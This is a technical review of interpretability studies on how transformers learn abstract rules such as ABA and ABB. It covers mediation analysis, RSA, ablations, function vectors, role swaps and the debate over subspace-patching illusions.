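The idea for the first stage came from the abstractor, a modified transformer in which attention compares tokens but passes on learned vectors that don't depend on the tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary transformer can learn to do something similar. The last stage also requires the model to track which token has which role. Following earlier work, Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a vector for each token's role to the residual stream at that token.

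In this task, the symbol A always refers to the first item and B to the second, so predicting B amounts to an instruction to copy the second item. With only these two rules, no experiment can distinguish an abstract variable from a pointer to a position. This fits the proposal, which treats variables as pointers, but it limits what the results show about symbolic reasoning in general.

### Two pairs of prompts

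To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues built two pairs of prompts. The abstract pair keeps the token and changes its role, and the token pair keeps the role and changes the token:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pair, ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Abstract pair, ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
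| Token pair, original | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Token pair, swapped | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

They then copied a head's output from the second prompt of a pair into the run on the first. The pair and the position depended on the kind of head they were looking for:

| Heads sought | Prompt pair | Where they patched |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Abstract | Third item of each complete example |
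| Symbolic induction | Abstract | End of the prompt |
| Retrieval | Token | End of the prompt |

In all three cases, a head that behaves as proposed should move the answer from "ks" toward "ixe". For the abstract pair this is a demanding prediction, because "ixe" is what the ABB rule gives for "ks ixe" but is not the correct answer to either prompt. A head that carries the literal answer would only bring in "ks", which the model would already produce, so patching it should change nothing.

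The researchers also ran each experiment with an ABB prompt as the receiver and averaged the results. The averaging matters because both pairs change the order of the unfinished example. Patching a head that always copies the last item, whatever the rule, would move the output away from the expected answer when the receiving prompt follows ABA and toward it when that prompt follows ABB. Averaging largely cancels these two effects.

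### Scoring heads and ruling out chance

The causal mediation score is the change in the logit difference between the expected answer and the original one:

s = (f(c\*)[y\*] − f(c\*)[y]) − (f(c)[y\*] − f(c)[y])

Here c is the receiving prompt and c\* is the same prompt with the patch. The original answer is y, the answer expected after patching is y\*, and f(c)[y] is the logit of y on prompt c. Suppose the original answer A and the expected answer B have logits of 10 and 7 before the patch and 8 and 9 after it. The score is (9 − 8) − (7 − 10) = 4, and the model's answer changes from A to B. If the patch had produced logits of 9 and 8, the score would be 2 and the model would still answer A.

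A positive score therefore doesn't mean the answer changed. The strongest single heads in Llama-3.1 70B scored about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval, too little to close a gap of 3 like the one in this example.

The score also can't be read as a share of the total effect. Both prompts in the abstract pair have the same answer, so the total effect of switching between them is close to zero. The switch changes the rule and reverses the unfinished example. Either change alone would alter the answer, but together they cancel, so comparing only the two ordinary outputs would not reveal the rule. If each change alone shifted the logit difference by 4, the interaction would be 0 − 4 − 4 = −8.

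With 5,120 heads, some will have positive average scores by chance, so Yang and colleagues used a permutation test to set a threshold. If patching a head has no effect, the logit differences before and after the patch are interchangeable. For each prompt pair, the test swaps the two values with probability one half, which reverses the sign of the score. Suppose a head scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three pairs. Of the eight possible combinations of signs, only the original gives an average as high as 0.5, so chance would produce this result one time in eight. The researchers used 100 prompt pairs for each of the two rules and repeated the random swapping 5,000 times.

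If each head were tested separately at the 5 percent level, about 256 would pass even if none had any effect. The researchers instead controlled the family-wise error rate, the probability that even one head passes by chance. This means taking the highest average score among all heads in each round of swapping, and setting the threshold at the value this maximum exceeds in only 5 percent of rounds. A head that passes very probably has a real effect on prompts of this kind, though the effect may be small. Some heads had retrieval scores near −1, like the negative name movers in the name task, but the test detects only positive effects, so these heads aren't included in any stage.

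The locations of the effects matched the proposal. When the researchers patched the combined attention and MLP output of each layer, the abstract pair produced effects at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. The token pair produced effects at the end of the prompt in later layers. Relatively few heads within these regions passed the test.

### What the selected heads represent

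A mediation score at the third item doesn't prove that a head writes a role. The head could instead copy the literal second item to that position ("ilege" in "iac ilege iac", "iac" in "ilege iac iac"), and a later component could compare the copy with the third item to identify the rule. Patching this head would also change the answer, even though its output represents a particular token rather than a role.

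Attention patterns are evidence against this alternative. On average over 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule, with the highest-scoring heads weighted most, the abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB, whereas the literal copier would attend to the second item under both rules. The induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the third items, and the retrieval heads attended to whichever item of the unfinished example was the answer. The abstraction and induction heads showed their patterns more clearly for the second example than for the first.

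RSA tests the content directly. The researchers chose 40 sets of tokens and built four prompts from each, combining both rules with both orders of the unfinished example. One design matrix predicts high similarity for two prompts with the same role, whatever their tokens. The other predicts it only for prompts with the same token. They measured the match with Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. Besides each head's output, they analyzed its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it passes on:

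| Heads and design matrix | Outputs | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, role | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Abstraction, token | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Induction, role | 0.69 | see below | see below | 0.69 |
| Induction, token | 0.03 | see below | see below | 0.19 |
| Retrieval, role | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Retrieval, token | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

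The outputs follow the proposed sequence, from role to token. A head that copied the literal second item would score near zero on role because its outputs for different token sets would have nothing in common.

However, the role and token scores are not on the same scale. Comparing the 160 prompts at their final position gives 12,720 pairs. About half share a role, but only 80 share the predicted token. If matching pairs were more similar than the others by twice the standard deviation within each group, the correlation would be about 0.71 with the role matrix but only 0.16 with the token matrix. The retrieval heads' token score of 0.35 therefore reflects a sharper separation between matching and non-matching pairs than the induction heads' role score of 0.69.

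The similarity matrices for the abstraction and induction heads also show faint diagonal bands where two prompts share a token, so the heads' outputs retain some information about particular tokens. To test whether part of each output was nevertheless independent of the tokens, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell A from B using one set of tokens, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. Accuracy was 98.6 percent for abstraction heads and 98.1 percent for induction heads, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The outputs therefore encode the role in a form that carries over to new tokens. As with any decoding result, this doesn't establish that later heads use that part of the output.

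The queries, keys and values give a more detailed test. If abstraction heads compare tokens and pass on roles, their queries and keys should reflect the token and their values should reflect the role. The values do mainly reflect the role, and the queries reflect the token somewhat more than the role. The keys fit less well because they match the role matrix (0.62) almost as strongly as the values do, and much more strongly than they match the token matrix (0.22). Yang and colleagues call the keys a mixture. The attention patterns suggest that a small token component in the keys may still be enough to direct attention to the matching item. RSA shows what dominates the arrangement of a set of vectors, but a head may rely on a much smaller component of them.

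The original task could not separate two hypotheses about the queries and keys of the induction heads. Ordinary induction heads attend to a token when the one before it matches the current token. A symbolic version might match the preceding role in the same way, or it might match positions within an example. The researchers tested this with longer patterns, AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The fourth item of AABA and the third item of ABCB both follow a B, so their vectors should be similar under the preceding-role hypothesis but not under the position hypothesis. Position fitted better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding role.

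The heads also represented the role less distinctly when the model answered wrongly. Their average correlation with the role matrix fell from 0.63 on correct prompts to 0.49 on errors for induction heads, and only from 0.52 to 0.47 for abstraction heads. Both differences were statistically significant, but the small drop for abstraction heads suggests that many errors arise after the first stage.

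In all of these analyses, Yang and colleagues ran RSA only on heads whose mediation scores had passed the permutation test. For the main results, they averaged the similarity matrices of those heads, giving more weight to heads with higher mediation scores. This design would miss any other heads that represent the role just as clearly but don't affect the answer. Searching by similarity instead can identify different heads, as the comparison of function vectors with concept vectors will show.

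Selecting heads by mediation also guarantees part of the RSA result. To pass the mediation test on the abstract pair, a head must produce different outputs for ABA and ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The test does not require similar outputs for ABA prompts made from different tokens, so finding that similarity with RSA is independent evidence.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Yang and colleagues tested whether symbolic induction heads are the same as the induction heads described in earlier work. They measured ordinary induction by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and recording how much each head attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. Across all heads, this measure had a correlation of only 0.11 with the symbolic induction score. They conclude that the two sets of heads are disjoint, but the correlation supports a weaker conclusion,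 that a high score on one measure does little to predict a high score on the other. A few heads could score high on both without raising the correlation much.

The symbolic induction score agreed much better with a measure used to find function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few heads that together represent the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output at the end of the prompt with its average from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The average rise over prompts is the head's average indirect effect, which is the measure compared here. Yang and colleagues describe the heads identified by the two measures as essentially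 the same set.

This agreement is less surprising because the researchers calculated the average indirect effect on the same ABA and ABB task. Both measures patch the same position to test whether a head carries information about the rule, although they use different corruptions and output measures. The result shows that the symbolic induction heads would form the function vector for this task, but not that function vectors for opposites or translations also come from heads that operate on symbols.

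Patching position matters here too. When the researchers measured the average indirect effect at the third item of each example, it correlated at 0.47 with the abstraction score and 0.06 with the symbolic induction score. They suggest that abstraction heads first extract the rule from each example and induction heads then combine the results at the end of the prompt.

### Are the heads sufficient and necessary?

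To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively on 40 new prompts. For each stage, they started with the head with the highest mediation score and worked down the ranking until they had removed every head in the model. In one control, they removed the same number of heads from the same layers but chose those with the lowest scores. In the other, they removed heads at random and averaged the results over ten runs. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when they removed the top-ranked heads of any stage, but in the controls this happened only after they had removed almost all heads. From this and the mediation results, they conclude that all three kinds of head are "both sufficient and necessary" for the task.

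The researchers call the heads "sufficient" in the sense that changing the heads' outputs predictably changes the model's answer. This is a much weaker claim than saying the heads could do the task alone. When the researchers patch an abstraction head, the rest of the network is intact, and the answer changes only because later components turn the new role into a token.

The patched output also reflects the effects of earlier components in the run it came from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. If the corrupted prompt contains random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", even though the neuron needs the head to produce that output. A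 retrieval head's output likewise depends on the earlier stages of its original run.

A stricter test, like the faithfulness test of the name circuit, keeps only the proposed heads intact. For such tests, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studies a protein sequence model, sets everything outside the proposed circuit to zero. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test. Their controls come closer to it than their patching does, because the model could still answer after losing a large share of the heads outside the three stages. But some heads outside those stages remained intact.

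The evidence for necessity is better because it comes from removing heads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains why patching alone could not have shown necessity: a patch that changes the output shows that the chosen components can control the behavior, but other pathways might control it equally well. Here the probability fell to zero, which would not have happened if another pathway had been able to take over. Removing heads in groups also avoids much of the problem of backup heads, which can hide the importance of a head removed alone.

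Cumulative removal shows that, on average over 40 prompts, the model needs a group of top-ranked heads, but not that it needs each head in the group, since removing a head late in the sequence may do no further damage. Low-scoring heads may also matter, because if two heads work only in combination, patching either one alone may have no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that even a search that leaves each tested head in its restored state will find only one of the two.

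Yang and colleagues don't state whether they replaced the removed heads' outputs with zeros or averages, and Miller and colleagues found that this choice can change the result considerably. They also measured the damage only on the rule task. Removing retrieval heads might prevent the model from copying anything from its prompt, in which case the heads would be necessary for this task but not specific to it. The control that removed the lowest-scoring heads may also be too lenient, because some of those heads have negative scores and can work against the correct answer, so removing them might improve performance. The random control doesn't have this problem.

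### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the mediation analysis on 13 models from four families, using ten examples per prompt. All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the task almost perfectly and had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order of layers. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few significant abstraction heads for ABA prompts and none for ABB prompts.

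The researchers suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain scale of model or training data. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2, which has all three kinds of head, has only about 2 billion. The GPT-2 models also had significant symbolic induction and retrieval heads, so a head can be classified as "symbolic induction" in a model with little sign of the stage whose output it is supposed to use.

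They also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two tasks with more complex relations. In letter-string analogies, the model replaces the last letter with its successor, as in "i j k" to "i j l", or the first letter with its predecessor, as in "j k l" to "i k l". In verbal analogies, it gives a synonym or an antonym. The pairs again share an answer. For example, "idle" is a synonym of "lazy" and an antonym of "energetic". Mediation analysis showed the same order of early, middle and late heads in both tasks. For letter strings, MLP effects appeared mainly after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves a letter, then changes it to its neighbor.

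However, the heads were often different ones. These are the correlations between head scores for the two rules or relations within each task:

| Heads | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Correlations between tasks were at most 0.20 for abstraction heads and ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 for symbolic induction heads. Retrieval scores for verbal analogies were almost uncorrelated with those for the other tasks (−0.05 and −0.10). Yang and colleagues interpret these results as one strategy carried out by partly specialized heads.

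The correlation of −0.63 is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. If a head only signaled which relation to apply, patching it should help in both directions, and the correlation should be positive. One possible explanation is a head that favors words similar in meaning to the last word of the prompt, whatever the relation. After "lazy" it favors "idle", and after "energetic" it favors "active". The expected answer after patching is "active" in both directions, so moving this head's output from the "energetic" prompt to the "lazy" prompt gives a positive score, and moving it the other way gives a negative one. In the ABA and ABB task, averaging over the rules would cancel these effects. For verbal analogies, the researchers reported the two directions separately, so such a head could be mistaken for a symbolic induction head for antonyms.

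RSA could help to test this explanation, but Yang and colleagues used only mediation to identify the three kinds of head on these two tasks. The evidence that the heads represent roles independently of particular tokens comes from the ABA and ABB task. Even that task can be solved without all three stages. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch and found that symbol abstraction heads appeared, but a rotation of the residual stream replaced the other two stages.

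## Testing the three-stage account with fewer examples and newly trained networks

Most of the evidence for the three stages comes from large pretrained models that solve the rule task almost perfectly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested pretrained models with as few as zero examples, where they often fail. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch, varying the data and architecture. Both studies also changed a model's answer by adding an averaged vector to its activations, but researchers disagree about what such experiments prove.

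### From one example to ten

Wessel studied Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. With one example, Gemma completes 17 percent of ABA prompts correctly, Llama 60 percent and Qwen 27 percent. Gemma reaches 93 percent with four examples and 99 percent with ten.

Wessel repeated the mediation analysis of Yang and colleagues with one, two, four and ten examples. Gemma's scores grew up to eightfold with more examples. Its strongest symbolic induction head went from 0.9 to 7.4 on ABB prompts, and its strongest retrieval head went from 1.3 to 7.0. The leading heads stayed largely the same. Three abstraction heads, four induction heads and three retrieval heads were in the top five for their stage at every number of examples. Two random sets of five from Gemma's 208 heads would share 0.12 heads on average.

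Llama was about as stable as Gemma, but Qwen was less so. Only one abstraction head and one induction head stayed in Qwen's top five throughout, although more stayed in its top ten. Qwen also shows that the scores of the leading heads do not always rise as examples are added. The score of its strongest induction head rose from 2.2 with one example to 3.5 with two, then fell to 1.7 with ten.

The scores for few examples also come from a selected set of prompts, because Wessel kept only pairs that the model answered correctly. For ABA with one example, this excludes most of Gemma's answers. The scores therefore show that the heads contribute when Gemma succeeds with one example, but not that they do so on a typical prompt.

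### Patching across example counts

If one example produces the right signals but too weakly, stronger signals from a longer prompt should correct the answer. Wessel recorded the outputs of the significant heads on a ten-example prompt and patched them into a prompt that contained only the last of those examples. Wessel patched each stage at the same position as Yang and colleagues did.

With no examples, the prompt contains only the two tokens to complete, so it doesn't specify a rule. It also has no third item, where the abstraction heads act, so Wessel patched only seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads in Gemma. Given the same two tokens, Gemma then tended to answer with the first token when the patch came from an ABA prompt and with the second when it came from an ABB prompt.

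These are the percentages of ABA prompts answered correctly:

| Model and number of examples | No patch | Induction heads | Induction heads, different tokens | Retrieval heads | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama, one | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, one | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |
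| Gemma, none | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama, none | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, none | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |

The random heads are equal in number, come from outside the three stages, and are patched at the same positions. Patching them barely helped and sometimes hurt, so the choice of heads matters, and activations from a longer prompt are not enough by themselves.

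A more serious concern is that the patch may simply supply the answer. The two prompts share the tokens to complete, and retrieval heads carry the answer token by the end of the longer prompt. Wessel argues against this explanation because patching the retrieval heads alone gave Gemma 67 percent, well below the 88 percent from patching all stages. The difference shows that the other heads contribute, but the 88 percent still includes any contribution from the retrieval heads. In Llama and Qwen, patching retrieval heads alone did at least as well as patching induction heads alone.

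The control with different tokens is better evidence. The longer prompt follows the same rule as the shorter one but shares no tokens with it, so its induction heads can't supply the answer token. In Llama, changing the tokens made almost no difference. In Gemma with one example, the patch gave 69 percent of the improvement it gave with matching tokens, and in Qwen it gave 52 percent. The induction heads therefore carry information about the rule that works for new tokens, and in Gemma and Qwen they also carry some information tied to particular tokens. Wessel ran this control only on induction heads, so it doesn't cover the headline results for all stages.

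The mediation analysis compares ABA with ABB prompts, so it also misses heads that do the same thing under both rules, such as one that marks where each example ends. Wessel suggests that these missed heads explain why Gemma reaches only 88 percent with patching, compared with 99 percent with ten real examples.

Wessel concludes that the circuit is already present in the weights and that examples strengthen its signal. The first claim is true of any mechanism, because a model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt. The more informative result is that, in Gemma and Llama, more examples mostly strengthen the same heads instead of bringing in new ones.

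### A function vector instead of examples

In another experiment, Wessel replaced the examples with a single vector for each rule. She averaged the output of each of Gemma's 29 significant heads at the end of correctly answered ten-example prompts, summed these averages into a function vector, and added it to the residual stream at layer 12 when Gemma processed prompts with no examples.

| Condition | ABA correct (%) | ABB correct (%) |
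|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Function vector | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| Function vector, induction heads set to zero | 65.0 | 89.0 |
| Function vector, retrieval heads set to zero | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The vector can replace the output of the induction heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA. It works poorly without the retrieval heads, as expected if those heads turn the rule into a token. However, as in the removal experiment of Yang and colleagues, the damage from removing heads may not be specific to this task, and Wessel didn't remove an equal number of random heads for comparison.

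The vector was also 25 times its natural size. At its natural size, it raised ABA accuracy to only 2 percent. Accuracy was 22 percent at 5 times that size, 55 percent at 10 times, and 21.5 percent at 100 times. The random vector shows that direction matters, not just size. But a signal this strong could affect later layers in ways that ordinary examples never do, so the 86 percent is weaker evidence about Gemma's normal processing than the patches between prompts, which use head outputs at their natural size.

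### Networks trained only on the rules

Li and Webb trained transformers with the GPT-2 small architecture on prompts with one complete example and two more tokens, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe". Using mediation analysis, they identified three abstraction heads in layer 1. These heads' attention patterns and RSA results matched those of the abstraction heads in pretrained models.

To apply the rule without induction or retrieval heads, the network first brings both candidate tokens to the end of the prompt and stores them in separate subspaces for roles A and B. Over the next layers, a rotation that depends on the rule moves the correct token into the subspace the network reads its answer from.

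Li and Webb tested this with decoders. They always used the same two tokens, here called p and q, for the unfinished example. Under ABA, "p q" continues with p, and under ABB it continues with q. A decoder trained on ABA prompts to detect when p is correct could learn either "p has role A" or "p is the answer", because the two always coincide. Testing it on ABB prompts, where p still has role A but q is the answer, shows which it learned. Decoders always followed the role in layers 0 to 4 and the answer from layer 7 onward, with a changeover in layers 5 and 6.

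This is good evidence that the representation changes from role to answer. The evidence for a rotation is weaker. Li and Webb plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and saw them follow an arc from layer to layer, but they didn't intervene on the rotation.

The missing stages probably reflect how the networks were trained more than the number of examples in the prompt, since Wessel found induction heads in pretrained models even with one example. Li and Webb suggest that training on more rules, with more uncertainty about which one applies, might produce the missing stages.

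### The role swap and the flip rate

To test many networks without searching each one for heads, Li and Webb used a role swap. It works as follows:

1. At the example's third item, record the residual stream after each layer ℓ, and average it over 1,000 ABA prompts to get e(A, ℓ).
2. Do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens to get e(B, ℓ).
3. On a new ABA prompt, replace the stream z(ℓ) at that position with z(ℓ) − e(A, ℓ) + e(B, ℓ) at every layer. On an ABB prompt, exchange A and B.

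After the swap, "iac ilege iac ks ixe" should continue with "ixe" instead of "ks". The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the network now gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. Li and Webb usually measured it when a network first reached 95 percent accuracy:

| What they varied | Setting | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size, two rules | 50 tokens | 0 |
| | 100 tokens | 5 |
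| | 500 tokens or more | close to 100 |
| Number of rules, 100 tokens | 2 | 5 |
| | 10 | 95 |
| Role-token bias | 0 percent | 98 |
| | 100 percent | near 0 |

Role-token bias is the percentage of vocabulary tokens that fill only one role during training, half of them always in role A and half always in role B. At 100 percent, a network can learn which tokens go with which role without learning the rule. As the bias increased, accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell almost to zero. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a general representation of the role.

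However, Li and Webb measured that flip rate on prompts that reversed the tokens' usual roles, so the accuracy and the flip rate come from different tests. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 and full bias also did poorly on these reversed prompts without the swap. The comparison of vocabulary sizes doesn't have this problem. With 100 tokens and no bias, networks solved new prompts, yet the swap flipped only 5 percent of answers. The comparison of rules has a different problem, because the ten rules use five-token patterns instead of three-token ones.

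In networks trained with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after accuracy had leveled off. Li and Webb infer that these networks first rely on statistics of individual tokens and learn a symbolic solution later.

They also tested whether symbolic mechanisms depend on features of the transformer, using a vocabulary of 10,000. Giving each token position its own MLP weights left the flip rate at 100 percent, as did using one set of weights for queries, keys and values. Replacing the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network lowered the flip rate to about 90 percent. A plain MLP with no attention reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

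The MLP result is harder to interpret. In a transformer, the swap changes the activation at one token, but this MLP network has no separate stream for each token, so Li and Webb added the vector to its entire hidden state. The flip rate shows that a fixed vector can switch the rule for new tokens, but not that the network has anything like an abstraction head. Li and Webb leave its mechanism as an open question.

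Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from data diversity rather than architecture, but their comparison of model sizes complicates this. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0 percent when it first solved the task, while a 2-layer transformer trained on the same kind of data had a rate of 96 percent. They suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity for the statistical solution. The results support the claim that these features of attention are unnecessary, but not the claim that data alone determines which solution a network learns first.

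The pattern also held in a second task, where the network must link each name to the word that follows it. For example, "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should continue with "tall". A similar swap flipped 100 percent of answers without role-token bias and 44 percent with full bias.

### The subspace-patching illusion

A high flip rate shows that one vector, computed from some tokens, controls which rule the network applies to other tokens, but it does not show that the network normally uses this vector. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated that patching only part of an activation can change a network's behavior through a vector the network does not normally use.

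Let a and b be a component's activations on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from a into b along v gives b + (v·a − v·b)v. This changes the answer only if a and b differ along v and later layers respond to v. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The first is causally disconnected, meaning that a and b differ along it but later layers don't respond to it. The second is dormant, meaning that changes along it could affect the output but a and b have the same value along it. If v is the sum of the two, patching along v turns the difference along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one.

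Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the sum of the first two directions changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input, although the third value is still 1. No real input could produce this state, because the second value is always 0 without patching.

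They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. Using distributed alignment search, they trained one direction in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, and one in the residual stream after layer 8, to transfer the order of the two names. The percentages give the average loss of logit difference. Above 100, the model on average prefers the wrong name:

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
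|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Entire activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that later weights ignore, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They recommend working in the residual stream and checking more than the final answer. They also use the illusion to explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't store it, since a change to the weights can also activate a dormant pathway.

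### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part.

Their main example is the third hidden value of the toy network, which does carry the signal. When they remove the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test that Makelov and colleagues use therefore makes a genuine direction look like an illusion.

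That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues restore it to length 1, and the genuine direction then keeps its full effect. The illusory direction does too, because the network has a single output and both directions leave the same remainder once the disconnected part is removed. Removing that part therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' broader objection, although their number doesn't hold for the original procedure.

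Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes almost half the logit difference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that the direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others.

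The reply shows that having a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss a direction. It doesn't explain why the learned MLP direction changes the output in a way that the whole MLP doesn't. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found similar directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

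### Whether the illusion affects the role swap

The role swap largely avoids this problem. It uses the average difference between ABA and ABB prompts, and by definition the prompts don't differ along a dormant direction, so the average contains almost none of it. In the toy network, the difference between inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4). Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), the same state that an input of 5 produces. Li and Webb also make the swap in the transformer's residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

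Li and Webb also did not train the vector to change the answer. This matters because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, and training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine scored 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the entire stream. A difference of averages doesn't have this bias because nobody selects it for its effect.

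Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including ones based on average differences, produce activations unlike those from ordinary prompts. This is harmless if the deviation doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer. An average difference can activate such a pathway because it doesn't capture how the role and the particular tokens combine in a single activation.

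The role swap has another risk because it changes every layer at once. The residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so unless the procedure corrects for this, the shift at a later layer includes the vector added there and those added at earlier layers, and could become much larger than the natural difference between the rules. Li and Webb could test this by comparing swapped activations with those of real ABB prompts, and by making the swap at a single layer.

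A low flip rate is also ambiguous, because the network may never have learned the role, or it may represent the role differently for different tokens or at another position. For the transformers with large vocabularies, Li and Webb's attention patterns and RSA results agree with the high flip rate. The conclusion that the networks with low flip rates lack a symbolic mechanism depends much more on the swap, though failures on reversed prompts support it for small vocabularies with strong bias.

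## Networks with known features: when similarity scores mislead

Yang and colleagues used RSA to argue that the attention heads they studied represent roles, and Li and Webb used it to support the same claim about newly trained networks. In a pretrained model, researchers don't know beforehand which features a head encodes, so they can't check the similarity score against a known answer. They can if they train a network to compute features they have chosen.

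### An easy and a hard feature

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is whether an odd number of four other inputs are on, so changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The remaining inputs are noise. After training, the networks output both features perfectly on new inputs.

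The researchers then used linear regression from each feature's value to the last hidden layer's activations to measure how much of the variation in that layer the feature explains. The easy feature explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Representation biases*, 2025).

The network still uses the hard feature. In one network, the researchers computed the difference between the activation patterns for "feature present" and "feature absent", then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could reverse every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took smaller changes than reversing those about the easy feature. Variance therefore measures how far apart the network places a feature's values, not how much an output depends on them.

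Part of the gap comes from learning order. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "X or Y but not both" by combining "X or Y" with "not both", or by combining "X without Y" with "Y without X". These methods use different intermediate values, which produce different geometries. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

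Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. But the bias sometimes favors harder features. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color faster, and some MLPs trained with dropout ended up slightly favoring the hard feature. So no standard correction would work for every network.

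### What RSA concluded about the networks

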